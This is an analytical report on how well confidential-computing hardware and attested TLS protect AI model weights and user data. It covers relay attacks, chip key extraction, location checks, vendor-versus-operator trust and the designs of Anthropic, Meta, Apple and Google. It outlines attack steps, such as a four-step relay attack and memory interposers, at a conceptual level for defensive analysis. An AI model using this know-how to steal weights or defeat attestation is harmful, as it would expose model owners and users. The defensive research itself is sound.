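Shen and Qin extracted the starting secret of an AMD Zen 3 server chip with software alone. Since then, blocking known stolen keys has offered little protection, because any operator could extract another. Developers who want to be safe from this attack should refuse all Zen 3 servers. AMD saw no need for action, so each developer has to decide alone and accept having fewer servers to choose from.

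### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Revocation is no help when the attestation report is genuine but comes from the wrong machine. Developers usually send the key to their weights over TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web traffic. In attested TLS, the server includes an attestation report so that the client can check what is at the other end. A relay attack defeats this check as follows:

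1. The developer's client tries to connect to a confidential VM, but reaches the attacker's machine. The client sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine confidential VM, which returns a signed report containing it.
3. The attacker passes this report to the client, which finds nothing wrong with it.
4. The client sends the decryption key over its encrypted connection, which ends at the attacker's machine.

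The attacker needs neither a vendor's key nor physical access to a server. TEE.fail used the same technique with an Nvidia report borrowed from another computer.

The usual defence is to have the chip sign something that belongs to the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) formally analyses seven ways to do this. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that looks for ways to break a protocol by intercepting and redirecting its messages. All seven methods produce the attestation report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the client and server agree on keys.

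Four of the methods put a single value in the report: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value called the early exporter that both sides compute from the client's first message, or the server's public key. The other three combine the attestation nonce with the early exporter, the public key or both. The researchers found all seven insecure.

A nonce doesn't stop the attacker, who can forward it to the genuine VM. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) explains that checking the public key helps only if nobody outside the VM has the matching private key, which is needed to complete the handshake. The private key may leak through a bug, or somebody may have created it elsewhere and sent it to the VM. An attacker who has it can fetch a fresh report from the genuine VM and complete the handshake with the client.

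Attestation should tell the client that its connection ends inside a particular chip, but the public-key methods can't do that once the private key has leaked. A stolen private key would break an ordinary TLS connection too, so the attack on these methods is narrower than the headline of SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) suggests. Such a leak is realistic, because the TEE.fail team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM. Sardar and colleagues add that a VM could generate a predictable key. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested TLS product.

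On Google Cloud, CENSUS included the hash of a TLS certificate in the VM's quote. This method also depends on the certificate's private key staying inside the VM.

### Why the handshake is too early

The property that Sardar and his colleagues tested can be written as

client accepts (*e*, *x*) and VM produces (*e*, *y*) ⟹ *x* = *y*

Here *e* is the attestation report, *x* is a secret from the client's connection, and *y* is the corresponding secret from the connection on which the VM produced the report. If *x* and *y* can differ, the client may accept a report from someone else's connection.

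The researchers tested this property for three secrets: the basic secret that the client and server share, one that encrypts part of the handshake, and the application traffic key, which encrypts what the client sends afterwards. Developers need the property to hold for the application traffic key because it protects the key to their weights.

That third secret depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one. A report that the server sends earlier in the handshake can't be tied to the secret, which doesn't exist yet. Sardar concludes that attestation during the handshake can achieve the property for the second secret at most.

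The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the established connection. They argue that any secure method must involve a secret shared by the two ends, since an attacker can copy or forward everything else. This requires changes to applications but not to TLS. The same mechanism can attest a server again during a long connection, which many uses require anyway. In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a proof of security.

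### How the makers responded

The researchers first reported the flaw on October 7, 2025. The public record, CVE-2026-33697, followed on March 26, 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It describes relay attacks that use extracted TLS keys against Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs.

| Product or specification | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw and published an advisory in March |
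| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July, but the researchers still considered it vulnerable |
| Privasys's TLS software | Published advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | The project archived the code in July |
| A draft internet standard for attested TLS | Its authors withdrew it in July |
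| Meta's AI system | No acknowledgement listed, and the researchers still considered it vulnerable |

SC Media identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses. According to Sardar, Meta's design originally relied on the client's TLS nonce and passed an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits, but the review didn't use formal methods. Meta later changed its specification to combine an attestation nonce with the server's public key, a method the researchers also found insecure.

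Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because it has a higher severity score than hardware attacks such as Fabricked. The comparison isn't very informative, since TEE.fail, for example, has no score. Their list of published records also makes the problem look more widespread than it is, because half of its 14 entries concern Privasys and three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. The relay attack is a better reason to take the problem seriously, because it could deliver the decryption key to the wrong machine even if every chip worked perfectly.

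### Lists of approved processors

Participants in an IETF discussion of these findings asked how a relying party should learn which chips are legitimate. A vendor's certificate shows only that the vendor made the chip. The operator could provide a list of the processors it owns, and the developer could refuse quotes from any others.

Such a list would stop an attacker from forging quotes with the PCK of a server bought elsewhere, because that server isn't on the list. The attacker would instead need a key from a listed server, and would probably have to get past the data centre's guards or bribe someone inside.

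A list of approved servers doesn't stop relay attacks, because the relayed report may come from a genuine server on the list. Developers need both the list and a secure way to tie the report to the connection.

Flashbots, which runs Ethereum services in confidential VMs, has added a location check to its verification software. Google publishes a registry of the servers it uses for confidential VMs, and the verifier looks up the machine's identity, taken from its PCK certificate, in that registry. The check is simple and needs no new hardware, but it works only for Google's servers.

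Microsoft's Azure cloud instead provides a signed statement that a VM is running there. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the measurement in an Azure TDX quote covers Microsoft's management layer, and the developer has to rely on that layer to measure the customer's software. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it. The developer gets evidence of where the VM is, but has to trust more of the operator's software.

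Intel has designed a more general system called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), in which the operator or a company acting for it signs a file linking a server's identity to its owner. The relying party compares the identity in the file with the one in the quote. Intel doesn't sign the file, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) acknowledges that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

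Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke one individually. Bronk and colleagues at Intel recommend shorter periods and a factory reset when a server changes hands. The reset gives the server a new identity, so the old endorsement no longer matches. This also makes the reset more useful after a key leak, if developers require a current endorsement and the operator withdraws the old one or lets it expire.

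Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that a server stolen without a reset keeps its identity and can still pass the check. A dishonest operator could also let someone take an endorsed server away.

POE is still new. The first version of Intel's tool, which Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could only extract server identities. By July 2026, Intel's tools could also sign and check endorsements.

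### Proving that a chip is in a data centre

An approved list identifies a server's owner, but a dishonest administrator could still run an altered hypervisor on the server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines evidence from the processor with a record of the software started on the server. The server's TPM keeps this record, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM.

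When a customer rents a whole server, DCEA records the firmware, host operating system and other host software as they start. The TPM signs only if these match an approved configuration. The confidential VM puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its attestation report, and the verifier checks this report and the TPM's, then compares the measurements they share. Flashbots, which helped develop the method, says this catches an attacker who runs the VM at home and forwards requests to a TPM in a real data centre, because the VM's report would contain the hash of a different TPM key.

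DCEA relies on the processor's own evidence being sound. An attacker with a stolen PCK could probably rent a cloud server, write the hash of the server's TPM key into a forged quote and copy the matching measurements. To catch this, the developer would also have to check the processor's identity.

The Proof of Cloud alliance, which shares its name with the paper, instead uses a public registry that links the identities of Intel and AMD chips to the places where members have verified them, according to zkVerify (2025), one of its members. Several members sign each entry, so no single company can add a false one. Phala, whose software the TEE.fail researchers attacked, is among the companies behind the project.

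So far the alliance relies on people to confirm that a provider controls a particular chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that plans to add DCEA and continuous monitoring had not been implemented, that the public couldn't yet search the registry, and that checking every processor by hand doesn't scale. A witness can confirm where a server is during a visit, but not whether somebody extracted its key beforehand or will move the server afterwards.

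### Trusting whoever vouches for the location

All these checks depend on a party outside the chip. Google's registry and POE depend on the operator or its representative, DCEA on the provider that certifies the TPM, and the alliance's registry on its witnesses. Such proofs identify the provider that customers were already relying on to prevent physical attacks, but Flashbots acknowledges that they don't remove trust in cloud providers.

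After the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The Secret Network, for example, admits servers on Azure automatically because Microsoft vouches for them. Other servers need a place on an approved list or a vote by the network.

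Location checks can help an AI developer who rents servers from a large cloud company, because they make it harder for an outsider or a dishonest reseller to pass off a machine in an unguarded building as one of the company's servers. They don't protect against the company's own technicians, who can physically reach servers that pass the check. If the developer installs its model on a customer's premises, the customer might be the only one who can vouch for the server's location, and proof that the server is in the customer's building would only confirm that the customer can open it.

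## Trust in the chip vendor compared with trust in the operator

Location checks are useful only to a developer who trusts the company that runs the location. This is hard to reconcile with the usual description of confidential computing as replacing trust in the operator with trust in the chip vendor. If that description were accurate, an attacker who had broken the vendor's security wouldn't need anything from the operator. The table shows what each main attack required, how far the damage spread and what the vendor could do about it. "None" under equipment means the attacker needed no special hardware.

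| Attack | What broke | Access needed | Equipment cost | Exposed by one success | Patchable | In the vendor's stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching (AMD) | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys | Physical access to any Zen 3 server chip | About $42 | Many machines | No | No |
| Software extraction from Zen 3 (AMD) | The same secret | Full control of one server | None | Many machines | Not on chips already sold | AMD saw no need for action |
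| Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak (Intel) | SGX attestation keys | Software on one machine, with administrator rights for some attacks | None | Many machines | Yes, over months | Yes, in practice |
| WireTap and TEE.fail (Intel) | SGX and TDX attestation keys | Interposer and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Many machines | No | No |
| Battering RAM (Intel and AMD) | SGX secrecy and SEV-SNP integrity | Interposer and software on the host | Under €50 | The server under attack | No | No |
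| DDRop (Intel and AMD) | Freshness of memory, and TDX measurements | Interposer and control of the hypervisor and BIOS | $159 | The server under attack | Not fully | No |
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Staleus and Mior (AMD) | The records behind isolation and attestation | Control of the hypervisor, and sometimes the BIOS | None, apart from a PCIe card for Mior | The server under attack | Yes | Yes |
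| EntrySign (AMD) | The signature check on microcode | Administrator rights on the server | None, once the shared key was known | The server under attack | Yes | Yes |
| Skyfall (AMD) | Secrecy of a VM's registers | Control of the hypervisor | None | The VM under attack | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Relay attacks on attested TLS | The link between a report and a connection | A position on the network and a leaked TLS key | None | Connections that rely on the leaked key | Yes, by the software's makers | Not a chip vendor's product |

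The last two columns nearly match. AMD and Intel patched the software attacks they accepted responsibility for, but took little action on the physical ones they had never promised to stop. The software extraction from Zen 3 fits this pattern less well, because it needs no physical access and AMD still declined to act.

Vendors have sometimes made a physical attack harder without accepting responsibility for preventing it. Wilke, in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, describes how an attacker with brief access to the memory modules could once create memory aliases that let software on the host forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. After AMD and Intel added start-up checks, an attacker had to leave a device like the one used in the Battering RAM attack in the server, where somebody might find it.

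### Cryptography that nobody can replace

An operator that catches a dishonest technician can dismiss them and revoke their access the same day. A vendor can usually replace firmware within months, but it can't change the circuits in chips it has already sold, including the circuits that encrypt memory.

The Battering RAM researchers told The Hacker News that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues say that more research is needed on combining large protected memory with encryption that produces different ciphertext each time the same data is written, so the vendors may not yet have a design they could build.

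*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that circuits to meter the calculations an AI chip performs would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of those chips into use would take four more years. Memory encryption with freshness checks might take less time to develop, because the first version of SGX had it. Getting it into use would probably take about as long, since operators keep their servers for years.

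Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running AI models inside TEEs, warns that mathematical breakthroughs or quantum computers could break the signature algorithms that the whole system depends on. Vendors could probably switch attestation reports to a new kind of signature with an update, because the programs that sign them are software or firmware. But they couldn't update the boot code in read-only memory, which checks the signature on the first firmware. Anyone who could forge that older signature could load their own firmware underneath the new attestation software and have the chip sign whatever they liked.

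Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief can copy encrypted weights now and keep them until there is a way to decrypt them. Replacing the chips in the meantime wouldn't protect the stolen copy.

Designers can put less of the root of trust in fixed circuits. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, the security chip on Google's servers accepts signed updates that can repair flaws even in its root-of-trust firmware. But this gives more power to whoever signs the updates, as with AMD's microcode.

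Until the hardware changes, developers tend to argue that an attack would be too difficult. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, acknowledges that traffic between several Hopper GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted. Meta considers the risk somewhat lower because the connection is fast and there is no equipment on the market to tap it. People made much the same argument about server memory when an interposer was thought to cost $170,000. NVLink may well be harder to tap, but developers would have no warning if someone found a cheap way to do it.

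### How vendors and operators differ

Far more people have access to a rented server than can sign with a chip vendor's key. The operator's administrators, technicians and contractors all work near the machine, and the operator can reach the weights but can't certify that a machine is genuine. Few of the vendor's staff can sign, and they usually have no access to the server. If one of them certified a false machine, they would still need someone to send the developer's VM to it before they could get the weights.

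Developers would struggle to notice abuse by either the chip vendor or the operator. On an ordinary server, an administrator who copies memory may leave traces in the operator's logs, which the customer never sees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that outsiders find it hard to verify an operator's limits on its own staff. Cameras and access records might catch a technician, and the operator has a commercial reason to check them. Abuse of a stolen attestation key is probably even harder to notice, because nobody can monitor a key that a thief uses on a private computer.

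A failure at a chip vendor can also affect more customers than a failure at an operator. A dishonest technician at an operator endangers only that company's customers, and perhaps only those whose data is processed in one building. Meta and Google both use AMD processors in their private AI services, and Meta and Apple both use Nvidia GPUs in theirs, so one serious flaw could affect several competitors at once. Sharing a vendor makes repairs easier, because one update from AMD can protect customers of every cloud that uses its processors.

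Governments can order an operator to hand over data from an ordinary server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that confidential computing protects users' queries from subpoenas, but this is true only if the operator has no other way to access them. InfoQ (2025) relayed a reader's objection that the manufacturer of a TEE holds the keys and could share access if compelled or willing. The objection is well founded for Intel, which keeps copies of root keys, but a government would also need the operator's cooperation. For an American developer using an American cloud, Intel and the cloud operator would be subject to the same courts.

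The vendors' long record of failures is partly due to how closely researchers examine their chips. Any university can buy a server processor, attack it for a year and publish the result, but outside researchers have no similar way to test whether a cloud company's technicians take bribes. Comparing published failures would therefore make operators look safer than they are.

Paid audits fill only part of this gap, and often take the vendor's chips as given. NCC Group (2025) had ten consultants spend a total of 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, but the scope excluded the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. In its review of Meta's service, NCC Group (2025) concluded that the enforceable guarantees depend mainly on the robustness of AMD's and Nvidia's technology. Neither the auditors who examine what the AI company built nor the academics who attack the chips can routinely inspect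 how a vendor stores its root keys.

### When an attacker has to defeat both

For most of the attacks in the table, trust in the chip vendor is better seen as adding to trust in the operator than as replacing it. Even TEE.fail, which Schneier describes as a three-minute attack, requires an interposer and control of the host. EntrySign, Skyfall and Mior all require privileges that the operator is supposed to guard.

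A dishonest administrator without a working exploit sees only encrypted data, and a thief who has a vendor's key but no access to the operator's machines cannot use it. Trust in the vendor does replace trust in the operator when the operator itself is the attacker. Such an operator already controls the host and the building, so only the vendor's protection keeps it from reading the model weights.

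A small calculation shows how much the second obstacle is worth. Let *a* be the chance that someone gains control of the developer's servers through the operator, *b* the chance that this person also breaks the vendor's protection, and *v* the chance of losing the weights through the vendor alone. On an ordinary server the risk is *a*. On a confidential server it is about *ab* + *v*, ignoring the tiny chance that both kinds of loss happen. The exchange pays if

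*ab* + *v* < *a*, or equivalently *v* < *a*(1 − *b*)

Take some invented numbers: *a* = 5%, *b* = 20% and *v* = 0.5%. Then *ab* is 1%, and the total risk falls from 5% to 1.5%. The chance of loss through the vendor alone could rise to 4% before the developer would have done better with an ordinary server. The result is much more sensitive to *b*:

| Chance that the attacker also breaks the vendor's protection (*b*) | Risk on a confidential server |
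|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 5.5% |

The gain disappears at 90%. The figure for an insider with physical access, some skill and control of the host may be close to 100%, because interposers are cheap and the vendors don't try to stop them.

The last row probably exaggerates the harm. An ordinary server's processor could also contain a back door, so *v* should include only the risk that confidential computing adds. That risk may be very small, since most ways of abusing a vendor's power also require help from someone at the operator. For a developer who would have rented the same server anyway, the worst outcome is probably that the protection achieves nothing.

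The protection can increase the developer's risk, though, if the developer trusts it too much and switches to a less careful operator. Suppose the developer moves from a careful operator to a cheap one where *a* is 30%. With *b* and *v* unchanged, the risk is 6.5%, compared with 5% at the careful operator without the protection.

*b* also changes over time. If it were 10% for eight months out of nine and 100% in the ninth, while a new flaw went unpatched, it would average 20%. But that average would overstate the protection against an intruder who already had access to the operator's systems and could wait for the ninth month.

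### The case made by each side

The vendors and cloud companies argue that their systems have several layers of protection. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes physical security as one part of a defence that also includes Google's own security chips, some based on open-source designs. For the servers that Apple rents, Google Cloud says it combines its Titan chip with Intel's and Nvidia's protections, and that it built an open-source host stack with Apple so that outsiders can inspect the software underneath the VMs.

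Cloud companies also try to separate the operator from the verifier. Google Cloud lets customers have Intel's Trust Authority check their VMs if they don't want the company that supplies the machine to also vouch for it. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a certificate company, is another independent party that provides attestation for Google. NVIDIA can cite Apple's choice of its GPUs as evidence that a demanding customer accepts the technology.

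This argument holds up well against any single dishonest company or employee, but it is weaker than the number of layers suggests because some of them share a foundation. For example, Intel's verifier is independent of Google but still depends on Intel, and it would have accepted the quotes forged in the TEE.fail attack until Intel learned which key to revoke.

The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to depend on the operator. In their poster, Chuang and colleagues tell users of TEEs to make sure they trust their cloud, but needing that trust removes much of the benefit the technology seemed to offer. KU Leuven said that attackers could reach a server's motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that Battering RAM could then work without leaving a trace.

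The TEE.fail researchers told The Hacker News that an attacker could go beyond theft and return incorrect output while faking a successful attestation.

Physical access isn't always necessary either. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recorded which parts of memory a confidential VM used while it split a user's prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. They could reliably recover the prompt from one recording. The attack runs entirely in the operator's software. The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. They object that most deployments leave such side channels out of their threat model, which passes the problem to application developers who lack the tools to deal with it.

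TDXRay doesn't recover the weights that a model's owner wants to protect. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, far too many to read through a slow leak. But the key that decrypts them may be only 32 bytes long, so an attacker who can extract only a small amount of data will look for the key.

AI developers mostly accept the vendors' technology and hope it will provide the protection that the researchers say is missing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a model owner who wants to keep the weights secret without trusting the service provider or the users. Cohere's *Security Model* promises to protect customers' prompts even from the infrastructure operator. The LessWrong essay argues that if a company decrypts its weights only inside the system that protects users' queries, a thief has to break the same protection to get either, so money spent on privacy also makes the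 weights more secure.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry group's more modest standard, which is that attacks on confidential computing should not be "economically or logically viable". Interposers are now cheap, so the main difficulty in a physical attack is getting the right people to help.

The vendors and the researchers disagree less about the chips than about whether customers think they are paying for protection from a dishonest operator.

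### How four AI services assign the remaining trust

Anthropic, Meta, Apple and Google have each described how they use, or would use, this technology. Apple's service runs on two kinds of hardware, which need separate rows.

| Design | What it protects | Operator | Chip designers | Whom the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Pattern Labs | Weights, user data or both | A cloud company, or a customer on its own premises | Left open | The chip designers, and the operator's guarantee about the root of trust |
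| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp users' messages | Meta | AMD and Nvidia | AMD, Nvidia and Meta's physical security |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, original version | Apple users' requests | Apple | Apple | Apple in all these roles |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple users' requests | Google | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Apple's software, and a combination of independent chip designers |
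| Google's Private AI Compute | Google users' data | Google | AMD and Google | Google in most roles |

Only the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design sets out to hide weights from the operator. It requires the service provider to guarantee that the hardware's root of trust is sound and that its private key hasn't leaked. An operator using Intel or AMD processors can't honestly guarantee that on its own, because it knows no more than its customers do about how the vendor stores its secrets. Amazon can come closer with its Nitro system, which it designs and operates itself, but then the customer has to trust one company as both hardware vendor and operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon promises no operator access in its terms of service and that an outside company checked the design.

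The paper also discusses who should hold the key to the weights. A key service run by the cloud company is convenient, but the company could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights itself. The developer can instead run and secure its own key server, or put the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a VM needs to load the weights.

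Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection from the most capable attackers. But under the report's recommendation, the TEE must also resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude most such attacks from their threat models, so their server products don't meet this requirement without additional physical security, such as guards and locks.

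Meta is the operator and owns the model, so nobody needs to hide the weights from it, but users want to hide their messages from it. Meta considers collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope because it says defeating the attestation would require such collusion. That claim was too confident by October 2026, since researchers had repeatedly forged AMD's attestation reports without AMD's help.

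The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and minimum firmware versions, and Meta publishes the identities of its authorised servers in a log kept by Cloudflare. These precautions should stop a forger who has the secret of a chip bought elsewhere. An insider who attacked one of Meta's listed servers could still succeed, and Meta relies largely on the security of its own data centres to protect against physical attacks.

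*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity, from a review Meta commissioned before launch. Meta's VM loaded some settings after the chip had measured it, so an insider could have made it run extra code while the attestation report still matched. The VM also accepted unmeasured tables describing the server's hardware, which a malicious hypervisor could have used to invent devices with access to the VM's memory.

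In a third case, the app relied on the firmware version stated in the attestation report instead of the one in AMD's certificate, so it could have accepted old, compromised firmware as new. Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. AMD and Nvidia made none of these three mistakes. In the calculation above, all three belong in *b*, which depends on the developer's own software as much as on the chip.

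According to MacRumors, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres until June 2026. Apple designed the chip, ran the server and wrote the software, so users could not shift their trust from the operator to a separate chip vendor. They still benefited from Apple's promise to publish its software and from the limits it placed on its own staff.

Apple later extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud while continuing to use its own servers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop someone with privileged access outside the VM. It treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and opens it to inspection. It also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation backed by roots of trust from at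 least two independent vendors.

The second root of trust is the most useful idea in any of the four designs. If an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking each root independently, and *a* is still 5%, adding the second root cuts the risk through the operator from 1% to 0.2%. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If one of the roots is Google's Titan chip, a dishonest Google would control it from the start, and Apple's users would again depend on the other vendor alone. Two roots should help a lot against an outsider with a stolen Intel key.

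Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that uses AMD's TEE for ordinary processors and runs the models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says that the TPU platform has properties comparable to those of a typical TEE. Google's systems compare each server's attestation with internal reference values and then give the server a secret key. Users' devices trust any server that can prove it has the key.

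At launch, outsiders couldn't check the complete chain, though Google published hashes of its software and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. The design can stop a single Google employee from reading users' data. It offers much less evidence that Google as a company couldn't read the data, because Google designs the TPU, runs the building, owns the model and decides which measurements are correct.

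Three of these four services protect user data, so their success would be little evidence that model weights can be protected the same way. Meta and Google hide users' network addresses through outside relays, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. They also delete the data after each session. Neither measure protects a model, because every server that runs it holds the same weights for as long as it runs. A thief can therefore attack whichever server is easiest.

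### Four attackers after the same weights

**A curious administrator** gets the least from a confidential server. On an ordinary server, they could copy the weights with standard tools in an afternoon. On a confidential one, the same tools return encrypted data, and reading the weights takes a recent exploit and a willingness to commit a serious crime. Here *a* may be fairly high and *b* close to zero, so the developer gains a lot. The gain depends on keeping the decryption key out of the operator's key service, where an administrator with the right permissions might be able to request it.

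**A remote intruder** may have the same control over software but can't install an interposer. The remaining attacks are ones that vendors patch, so *b* depends on how quickly the operator updates its servers and whether the developer refuses outdated ones. An intruder might also submit a forged report from a chip bought elsewhere, but a list of approved processors should stop this.

A sensible intruder would try to bypass the chips before attacking them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who steals an administrator's account at the developer, and could then simply edit the key service's policy to let themselves decrypt the weights. They also warn that if a developer retires a VM image because of a security flaw but its key server still accepts the image's measurement, an intruder can start the old image, exploit the flaw and take the weights from a machine that passes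 every check. Confidential computing greatly reduces the risk from remote intruders, but only if the developer protects its key server as carefully as the weights.

**A bribed technician** has the opposite kind of access. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their interposer takes minutes to install, so the physical part is no longer difficult. But a technician who replaces faulty memory modules may not be allowed to change the hypervisor or BIOS. If the operator keeps those jobs separate, the thief has to corrupt two people, or find a technician who can start a server with altered software and get the developer's VM assigned to it. At a small hosting company, one person may do everything, in which case *b* approaches 1 and the developer is relying on the operator's hiring, cameras and locks, much as it would without confidential computing.

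**A state** can use all of these methods and sometimes the law as well. The threat it poses depends mostly on which companies it can command. A foreign government with no authority over the operator or the vendor has to recruit insiders or break in, and having to get past both companies takes longer and raises its chance of getting caught. If a state can command only the operator, the main defence is the vendor's protection, which is weak against someone who can order the operator to open a server.

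A government with authority over both the vendor and the operator can deliberately cause both to fail, so multiplying *a* by *b* no longer makes sense. A second root of trust doesn't change this when all the vendors are in the same country, as Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google are.

Ansari, writing about chips that would help enforce AI treaties, argues that nobody should expect hardware to be tamper-proof against states. Instead, tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty, because other countries can respond once they discover a violation. It is less useful to a model's owner, because a state that has copied the weights will still have them after someone discovers the tampering.
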